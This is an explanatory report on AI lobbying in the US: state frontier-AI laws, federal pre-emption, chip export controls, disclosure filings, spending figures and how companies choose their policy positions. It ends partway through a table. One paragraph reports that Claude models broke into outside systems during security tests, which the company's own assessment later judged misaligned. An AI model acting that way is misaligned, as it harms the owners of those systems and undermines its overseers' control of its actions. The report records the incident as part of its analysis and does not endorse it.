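# Whose preferences get counted when companies lobby on AI policy

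## What is a company doing when it lobbies on AI policy?

Lobbying is trying to influence what lawmakers and regulators decide, usually by talking to them or their staff. Companies, unions and charities all do it, and in the United States the Constitution protects it as a form of petitioning the government. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence began to lobby heavily once governments started writing rules for the technology. They include frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and the chip makers that supply them. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put American AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025.

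A "company position" is what a company formally asks of government on a law or rule, in its own name. A company doesn't hold opinions the way a person does, so somebody inside it chose that position. Executives, employees and investors may have had different views on the matter.

### What the companies lobby about

Most of the American dispute is about a few state laws on frontier models, efforts in Washington to override them, and limits on selling advanced chips abroad.

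The argument over state laws became serious with California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost without considering how risky their use was.

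A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It is the only one of the state frontier laws already in force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

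New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but is stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large, privately held developers must also tell that office who owns 5% or more of the company.

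Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin only in 2028. An auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. The lead sponsors of these state laws want more than the laws require. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked the labs to negotiate a common pace of development among themselves, with outside verification, because they thought legislation was likely to move too slowly.

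Federal pre-emption means a national law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that faces a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another has an obvious reason to care about it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces a year of attempts, none of which had produced a statute by the end of November 2026:

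- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that called for a single, light national standard.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, sought comment on a policy statement under which state AI laws would give way where they conflict with federal rules.

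The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law in this way.

Congress could override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the three state laws. It would also create a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER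 Act Section by Section* (2026). The wording is still changing. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive, and the bill's next version will go before a House that Democrats control from January. So a company that says it supports federal pre-emption may be asking for a national standard that replaces Illinois's audits or for one that leaves them in place.

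Export controls on chips work differently, because an agency writes them under existing law and can change them quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses foreign sales of the processors used to train AI models. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Applications had faced a presumption of denial, but the bureau now reviews them case by case if the seller meets certain conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States.

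Since 19 November, BIS has also required exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so a company hoping to shape it would have had to reach people outside BIS.

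Congress may add to these controls by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to catch smuggling, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved all three. On 3 December the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a slate of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). None of these bills was law at that point.

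### How they do it, and what outsiders can see

The most direct method is to employ lobbyists. The company pays them out of its ordinary budget and, under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, must file a quarterly report listing the amount spent, the lobbyists' names, the subjects (often down to bill numbers) and the bodies they contacted. The report does not include the company's position, so a reader can learn that a lab's lobbyists contacted the Senate about the FRONTIER Act without learning whether they supported it, opposed it or asked for a change to one clause. The report also does not divide the spending by subject, so a company that lobbies on taxes, immigration and AI files a single total.

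The record has a larger gap at the top of the company. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client over three months. A chief executive who sees a few senators and the president in one quarter will normally fall well below that threshold, and so will not be named as a lobbyist. The people most likely to set the company's position can therefore argue for it in person and leave little trace.

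Many companies also hire outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports naming the client and the fee. The client's reported total should already include that fee, so adding the two counts the same money twice. These reports cover only federal lobbying. Three of the laws in dispute are state laws, and California, New York and Illinois each keep a lobbying register with its own rules.

Trade associations lobby in the name of all their members, who fund them through dues. The association files the lobbying reports, and outsiders generally cannot tell which members pushed for a position and which went along with it. An association's public position can also differ from what a member says privately. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".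 But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which drew on an interview in MIT Technology Review.

Foster's account is hard to confirm because Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also cosponsors the bill and has an interest in making it look practical. A company can also oppose a rule it considers feasible. But if Foster's account is right, the association's letter did not reflect what Nvidia believed about the technology.

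Comment letters are easier to interpret than lobbying reports because they contain a stated position and the reasons for it. When a federal agency proposes a rule or policy, it usually invites comments from anyone. A company pays its own staff or lawyers to write its letter, and the agency normally publishes it. The company need not include the letter in a lobbying report, since the Act exempts comments that are already part of a public proceeding. In its letter of 31 July, for example, EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission that the commission had no authority to pre-empt state law. A letter of this kind from a company is about the best evidence there is of its position, but lawyers draft it for public view, and its arguments may not be the ones that persuaded the executives.

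Companies also spend money on elections to help friendly candidates and oppose unfriendly ones. Federal law bars them from giving their own funds to candidates for Congress or the presidency, so they spend in other ways.

- **Corporate PACs** are political committees that a company runs but its employees fund, through voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a person each year. They can give to candidates directly, in small capped amounts, and they publish both the recipients and the larger donors. Staff supply the money, while the people who run the committee, usually managers, decide where it goes.
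- **Super PACs** may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, from companies as well as individuals, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They must name their donors. An executive's personal gift to one, such as those behind Leading the Future, a super PAC active on AI, is legally that person's own act and not the company's.
- **Non-disclosing advocacy groups** are nonprofits, usually under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that can campaign on policy without publishing their donors. They can also give to super PACs. The super PAC then names the group, and the trail ends there.

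### Whose position is it?

Three groups have some claim to be "the company". Executives and controlling owners run it day to day and normally decide its positions. In some firms, founders have nearly absolute power because dual-class shares give them more votes per share than outside investors. Workers build the products, and some of them know the risks better than the people who speak to Congress. Outside shareholders provide capital and bear the losses if lobbying wastes money or damages the firm's reputation. Managers may use the company's resources for their own ends instead of the owners', which economists call an agency problem. This can easily happen with a lobbying budget, since its returns are hard to measure.

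The groups overlap. A founder is both an executive and a shareholder, and an engineer with stock options may gain or lose more from a regulation as an investor than as an employee. The public has no vote in the company, and no company promises to represent it, but the laws at issue are supposed to serve it. Comparing a company's lobbying positions with public opinion therefore gives some idea of whether lobbying moves government towards what voters want or away from it.

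"The company wants federal pre-emption" could mean that the chief executive sincerely believes fifty sets of rules would hold the country back, that the compliance department would rather meet one deadline than three, or that a trade association agreed on the position among members with different interests. Most of the staff might even vote for it, though nobody asked them. Some claims about what a company wants have less support. Reuters described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of two of the chip bills on the word of one former congressional staff member who had dealt with the company, and Nvidia declined to comment. The description may well be accurate, but it is based on private conversations, not a formal company position.

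A group can agree with a company's position without having influenced it. Suppose a survey showed that 80% of a lab's employees supported independent audits, and the lab had endorsed Illinois's law. The staff might have pushed management into the endorsement. But people who favour regulation may have chosen to work at that lab because of its reputation, the executives may have persuaded the staff, or both groups may expect audits to burden smaller rivals more. The survey result would be the same in each case. Showing that the employees had influence would require evidence that the company would have asked for something else if they had wanted something else.

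Nobody can rerun a company's decision to see what it would have done if a group had not objected, so the evidence has to come from what the company asked for before and after the objection, and what else changed in between. Those other changes cause most of the difficulty. If a company drops its opposition to a bill a month after its engineers sign an open letter, and the legislature amended the bill in the same month, the letter, the amendment or both could explain the company's change in position.

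People can also influence a company's position without getting it to agree with them. Employees who want their company to endorse a bill may only move it from opposition to silence. If we just compare their views with the company's, they have lost, but they may have changed the outcome more than employees at another firm whose executives agreed with them from the start.

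## What do public records show about who lobbies on AI, and for what?

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is a fairly full example of a quarterly filing, covering April to June 2026. Anthony Cimino, one of the company's in-house lobbyists, signed it on 20 July.

### One lab's report, field by field

The form opens with the filer's name, address and registration numbers, and the quarter. On line 13, a company that lobbies for itself enters a single good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic's estimate for the quarter was $1.97 million, according to Quartz (2026).

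Beside the total, the filer ticks a box for the accounting method. In its first-quarter report, Anthropic (2026) chose Method A, which counts only what the Lobbying Disclosure Act defines as lobbying. A business may instead use the tax code's definition, which also covers lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public. Two companies that do the same things can therefore report different totals.

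The filer completes the rest of the form once for each general subject, listing the issues, contacts and lobbyists each time. Anthropic did so for seven: computer industry, science and technology, defence, health care, consumer safety, energy and labour.

The computer-industry list has 25 entries, and Anthropic repeated all of them in the science block. Twelve are numbered bills, including the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Nine are only themes, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". Other entries include a Commerce Department rule on chip exports, the federal budget and the defence bill.

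Anthropic's lobbying report describes its work on the Chip Security Act as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". It uses similar phrases for the other bills, and none of them shows whether Anthropic wanted the bill to pass. Nvidia and its rival chip maker AMD also reported lobbying on export-control rules early in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic has publicly called for tight controls on chip sales to China and Nvidia has argued for looser ones, but their lobbying reports don't record that disagreement.

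Filers may say whether they support or oppose a bill. One report for the last quarter of 2025, in congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, has the words "Lobbied in support of" before a description of legislation to rein in big tech. But the Act doesn't require this, and a company that hopes to negotiate a bill's wording has some reason not to put its position in writing.

The themes are even vaguer. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on federal pre-emption in June, during this quarter, but it had no bill number until July. Anthropic's lobbyists may or may not have discussed it under the theme "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards".

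Anthropic listed contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It did not have to give dates, the number of meetings or the officials' names. It did not list the Defense Department, even in the defence block, which includes military procurement, although the two had spent months in a dispute over how the department could use Anthropic's models. This may be because the Act does not count talks with career procurement staff, or talks that are part of a court case, as lobbying.

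Anthropic lists seven people as lobbyists. New lobbyists must disclose their earlier government jobs, and Anthropic reported three people with such jobs in the first quarter. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, another was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026, and Cimino worked for the House Financial Services Committee until 2012. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is not among the seven.

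The first-quarter report has three blocks but gives only one spending figure, $1.56 million. The same seven lobbyists appear in all three blocks and the lists of issues mostly overlap, so nobody can work out how much Anthropic spent on chip exports and how much on its dispute with the Pentagon.

OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic. The computer-industry block of OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists four topics (artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright) and no bills. The Lobbying Disclosure Act calls for bill numbers as far as practicable, and the two labs seem to have interpreted this differently. Counting bills would make Anthropic look much busier in Congress than OpenAI, but Anthropic may only have filled in the form more fully.

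The topics listed in lobbying reports can be broad enough to hide a good deal. OpenAI backed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and worked with the White House on it, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch. The order set up a voluntary scheme for government testing of AI models before release. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists OpenAI's topics for that quarter as copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. The order probably falls under cybersecurity, but a reader would have to know about it already to make the connection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also due to meet officials and lawmakers of both parties, and such meetings normally don't add a name to the report.

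### Counting the lobbyists

Individual lobbying reports contain little detail, but there are thousands of them, and several groups have searched the whole set for mentions of AI. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House of Representatives' lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 and flagged any entry that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists had at least one such entry. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

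The number of clients grew too, from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Many clients share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings. The rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

The 26% is the share of lobbyists who have AI somewhere in their portfolio, as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge. A hospital lobbyist who spends the year on Medicare payments and raises AI once counts as much as somebody who works only on chip exports. The same method ranks the US Chamber of Commerce first among clients with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Nvidia had 28, the same number as Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 31.

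The search also misses some of those who lobby on AI. For example, it would pass over a company that lobbies on data centres if it reports the subject as "energy infrastructure". The Act also doesn't cover some lobbying, such as in the committees that advise PJM, the operator of the power grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states.

Tanglis and O'Grady also argue that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their count of lobbyists can't show that, because Congress might have passed no major AI law for other reasons, and many of the lobbyists want opposite things. The music industry, for example, lobbies for stronger protection against AI companies that train on its recordings.

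### Counting the money

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses a different method to reach its figure of almost $130 million for 2025. It adds up the income that outside lobbying firms disclosed for work involving AI, which reporters identified using keywords that ranged from "large language model" to "smart glasses". Lobbying firms don't have to split their fees by subject either, so a fee that was only partly for AI work could count in full. But the total leaves out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying, so it excludes the salaries of in-house lobbyists. Nobody can say whether these two errors make the total too high or too low overall.

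The total also includes spending by AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which represents songwriters and publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported a Bloomberg Government total of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies roughly $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the earlier analysis described a lower figure, $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, as a record. The two analyses probably counted differently, so their figures don't show that spending rose by 40% in one quarter.

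In Oprysko's figures for individual clients, a company's rank depends heavily on which spending is counted. Microsoft led with more than $772,000 in fees to outside firms for AI work, about a third of the nearly $2.4 million it spent on all its lobbying. Coretsu, a start-up that sells AI tools to government, came second with $610,000. Anthropic was fourth at $490,000, and OpenAI paid $330,000. On this measure Coretsu ranked above Meta, which spent more on lobbying overall than any other technology company.

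Much of this lobbying has little to do with regulation, and Coretsu is one example. More than 100 clients hired lobbyists on AI for the first time that quarter. Some wanted to sell to federal agencies, and others, according to one lobbyist, mostly wanted to avoid surprises.

The companies' own reports come closest to a full account of what each one spends. The first- and second-quarter totals below are from Axios, except for Microsoft's first-quarter figure, which is from Oprysko, and Anthropic's figures, which are repeated from above.

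| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | nearly $2.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records for lobbying spending each quarter. Meta still spent more than either in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was slightly more than the $5.8 million that *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

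The growth came from companies that work mainly on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the latest rise came from each company.

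Meta's lead in total lobbying spending doesn't mean that it spends the most on AI policy, because its lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and energy. Microsoft's lobbyists also work on tax and software patents. A much larger share of Anthropic's spending goes to AI, but not all of that is for lobbying on legislation. The company spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times that a year later, when it was fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline. These disputes with the government would probably have led Anthropic to hire more lobbyists even if nobody had proposed a law on AI safety.

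Other published totals cover different sets of organisations. Using reports for the first quarter of 2026, the political reform group Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) gives a total of $20 million for 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Fortune (2026), reporting on the analysis, attributed the total to the 11 companies alone. Issue One also counted 307 lobbyists working for six of the companies: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

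Lobbying totals can differ even for one company in one quarter. Anthropic's own reports add up to $1.01 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $840,000 for the fourth, according to Legilist, a database of public records. But the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the same quarters. The newspaper probably counted the fees of Anthropic's outside lobbying firms twice.

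These totals all leave out some spending. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, and none of that appears under the labs' names. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, gets advice on how to present its case from a lobbying firm that isn't registered to lobby for it and so doesn't disclose the fee. Election spending is also separate, and much larger. According to Issue One, technology interests had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms by April.

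### Letters that state a side

Comment letters can contain much more detail than lobbying reports. For example, OpenAI's lobbying reports cover copyright in a single word. In February 2025, the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should include, and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI argued in its letter that developers should remain free to train models on copyrighted work, and Google asked for much the same.

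The largest recent study of such letters, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the evidence in them. The researchers searched the Federal Register, where US agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information. They kept 40 notices from 10 agencies that focused closely on AI and had led to a published government response, such as guidance or a report. These notices had drawn 13,698 comments.

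The researchers then dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with form letters from organised campaigns. They print two of the form letters, in which an artist and the owner of a small animation company make nearly identical objections to the copyright exemptions that OpenAI and Google wanted. After these cuts, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses were the largest group, with 709. The study is therefore mostly about organisations and shows little about what the public thinks.

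Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in comments. On letters they had marked up by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, then compared types of commenter with a statistical model that accounted for letter length, organisations that wrote several letters, and differences between the notices.

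A business letter of typical length had about four citations. At the same length, universities gave 2.4 times as many, advocacy groups and other civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

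The researchers looked for "information capture", in which regulated firms swamp an agency with technical material that outsiders can't match, and found little sign of it in the letters. But the absence of citations is weak evidence against capture. A frontier lab can describe how its models behave from its own testing, without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for that information. The study's method would score such a letter as poor in evidence.

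Tran and colleagues also conclude that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", who widen the range of choices before a regulator, while businesses act as "issue advocates", who narrow it. Both terms come from the science policy writer Roger Pielke. This is the least convincing step in the paper because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not record which policy each letter favoured. An advocacy group can cite many sources that all support the same policy.

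Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for more than half of all such citations. Those 38 included more civil society groups (13) than businesses (10). When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities.

Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. This may be the most important finding for working out whose position a letter contains. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience and leave the legal argument to their association. If so, a company's own letter may omit the argument the company is relying on most. The reported gap between Nvidia and its trade association on chip tracking would fit this pattern.

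The study does not measure whether the letters changed anything, because many of the 40 notices never led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that business commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

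### The European register

The European Union's lobbying records give more detail on meetings than the American ones, but less on money. Companies must join the EU's Transparency Register, run jointly by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, before they can meet commissioners and other senior officials. Each registrant gives a yearly estimate of its lobbying costs as a range, the number of people involved, the EU laws it is trying to influence and the associations it belongs to. The Commission separately publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, with the date and subject. These records can show that a company met a commissioner's staff about the EU's AI Act on a particular day, which the American form doesn't. Neither the register nor the American form shows what position the company took.

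Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, in a 2024 study that Tran and colleagues cite, analysed the positions organisations took in EU consultations on AI regulation. Every type of organisation supported some form of regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's harms and wanted laxer rules than other organisations did.

### What filings reveal about decisions inside a company

None of these forms has a space for naming who chose the company's position. The lobbyists listed on a report carry out a decision, and the person who signs it vouches for the figures. Anthropic listed "Acceptable Use Policy", the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon, in both of its reports for the first half of 2026. That entry would be the same whether Amodei had insisted on the policy's limits or employees had threatened to resign without them.

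The reports are better for showing when a company's lobbying changed. In the first quarter Anthropic listed one bill on AI and the economy, which would create a commission to study the subject. In the second quarter it added a separate labour section with that bill and two more, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The Clarity Act has a lower number than the commission bill, so it already existed when Anthropic left it out of the earlier report. The company's interest in jobs legislation rose that spring, possibly because of pressure from staff, a request from a senator's office or the arrival of new lobbyists, three of whom had joined the list a few months before.

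An employee can use lobbying reports to check whether the company lobbied on a particular bill, and an investor can see whether its total lobbying spending is growing. They could learn more from comment letters, but the agency publishes only the final version of each letter, and any disagreement over earlier drafts stays inside the company.

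## How does a company arrive at its position on an AI bill?

Companies rarely describe how they choose a position. The fullest account from a frontier lab comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who posted a long reply on X in December 2026 to a critic of the company's lobbying. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei describes two pieces of legislation that the company handled very differently.

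### Inside the company

The first was California's SB 1047, in 2024. Amodei and colleagues began by forecasting that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and they thought all the large companies hated it. Anthropic had about 500 staff and didn't count itself as large. For several weeks, Amodei spent many hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies about their objections, and studying how regulation had worked in other industries.

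Amodei then wrote several alternative structures for the bill and discussed them with its sponsors. Anthropic's lawyers turned one into formal language, and Amodei wrote most of the letter proposing the amendments. The legislature accepted some of them. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's letter to Governor Newsom that August, in which he wrote that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He also phoned the governor. The rest of the industry still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic wouldn't weaken it further to gain their support.

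The second was a draft federal AI safety bill in 2026. Some congressional offices asked Anthropic what its published policy ideas would look like as legislation. Amodei told the policy team to go ahead, and they wrote the text and shared it with a few offices. Amodei never read it, reasoning that the company wasn't seriously trying to pass it.

Amodei, the chief executive, wrote this account while defending his company. It gives him a large part in the effort that safety advocates might admire and a small one in the draft that angered them. But he also admits that he hadn't read a bill his company was circulating in Congress, which few chief executives would volunteer. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had already given a similar account of the draft's origins, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026)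 quotes at length.

The two accounts don't fully explain how the process begins or ends. Work on the federal draft began with a request from Congress, but nobody has described how a lab decides which of the many state AI bills deserve its attention. It is also unclear who approved the final text of the federal draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that the team went beyond its task, but in the Chinese translation, Amodei takes responsibility for the mistakes and doesn't clearly accuse the team of doing so.

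The role of safety researchers is also hard to see. In 2026, after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's own alignment assessment, published that September, judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The researchers may not have seen the letter before it went out, or they may have seen it and changed their minds as they learned more.

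There is less evidence about other labs, and most of it comes from documents rather than meetings. In June 2023 Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous year, while they were negotiating the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves. Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation by the time the paper came out. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed its 2024 letter against SB 1047, but his signature doesn't show who wrote it or who argued against sending it.

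Former policy staff have said little about particular bills. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on policy until October 2024, wrote when he left that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it had become hard to publish on some important topics. That suggests a long chain of approval for anything public, though he was describing research, not lobbying letters.

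A senior employee can also disagree openly with the company's lobbying. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to freeze state AI laws for ten years. That month Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, argued that a ban on state rules would hold the field back. The lobbying reportedly continued, so Horvitz either had no say in the decision or failed to change it.

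Trade associations add another step. An association needs to keep members who want different things, so it tends to settle on whatever objection they share. The political scientist Cathie Jo Martin described this in *Stuck in Neutral* (2000) as politics of the least common denominator. A member that strongly disagrees can argue in committee, lobby separately, stay quiet or leave. Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over the Chamber's opposition to climate rules. Leaving is rare, partly because the association may still be useful on tax or trade. Nvidia's reported disagreement with the Semiconductor Industry Association over chip tracking could have arisen from this kind of compromise, or Nvidia may have been glad to let the association object on its behalf.

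### Three explanations from political science

David Hart's review article *"Business" Is Not an Interest Group* (2004) argues that researchers should study individual companies rather than treat business as a single lobby with shared interests. Companies in the same industry often disagree, and each has its own managers and ways of reaching decisions. This leaves open why one company's position differs from another's.

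The simplest answer is **commercial interest**, meaning that a company works out which rule would earn or save it the most money and asks for that. But commercial interest can explain nearly any position after the fact. A lab's opposition to a safety law can be explained as avoiding the cost, and its support as trying to burden rivals. The explanation isn't very useful unless someone can tell in advance which position serves the company's interest.

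A second answer is that a company's position depends on the policy staff it employs. Martin's *Nature or Nurture?* (1995) supports this with interviews of executives at large American companies about a proposal to make employers provide health insurance. Companies with their own health policy specialists, and those that took part in policy discussion groups, were more likely to support health reform. The specialists brought in ideas from outside and helped managers see reform as a solution to a business problem. But the causation could also run the other way, since a company that already leans towards reform has more reason to hire people who work on it.

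The third answer is that companies ask for **what seems politically possible**. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that many employers who supported parts of the New Deal in the 1930s would have preferred no programme at all, and supported a mild one because they feared something worse. Their position was a response to the balance of power in Washington, and would change if the balance did. In a later example, the Chamber of Commerce accepted an employer mandate early in the debate over President Clinton's health plan, then opposed it in 1994 under pressure from House Republicans and some of its own members.

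Policy staff tell executives which rules are politically possible, and executives judge which of those would cost the company least. A founder's personal beliefs may also matter.

### Seven companies compared

The table covers six AI companies and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The liability column is about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many entries on pre-emption and export controls come from 2025, when OpenAI and Google sent the White House their proposals for its AI Action Plan. Some of these positions may have changed since.

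| Company | Federal pre-emption | State safety laws | Liability | Chip export controls | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed SB 1047; changed its position on Illinois's bills in 2026 | Backed an Illinois bill that would have limited it | Supported controls in 2025; had stopped by October 2026 | Signed Nvidia's open letter, a few days late |
| Anthropic | By December 2026, mainly as a minimum standard | Gave the amended SB 1047 cautious support; endorsed SB 53 | Would keep liability under state common law | Wants tight controls | Opposes a ban; did not sign Nvidia's letter |
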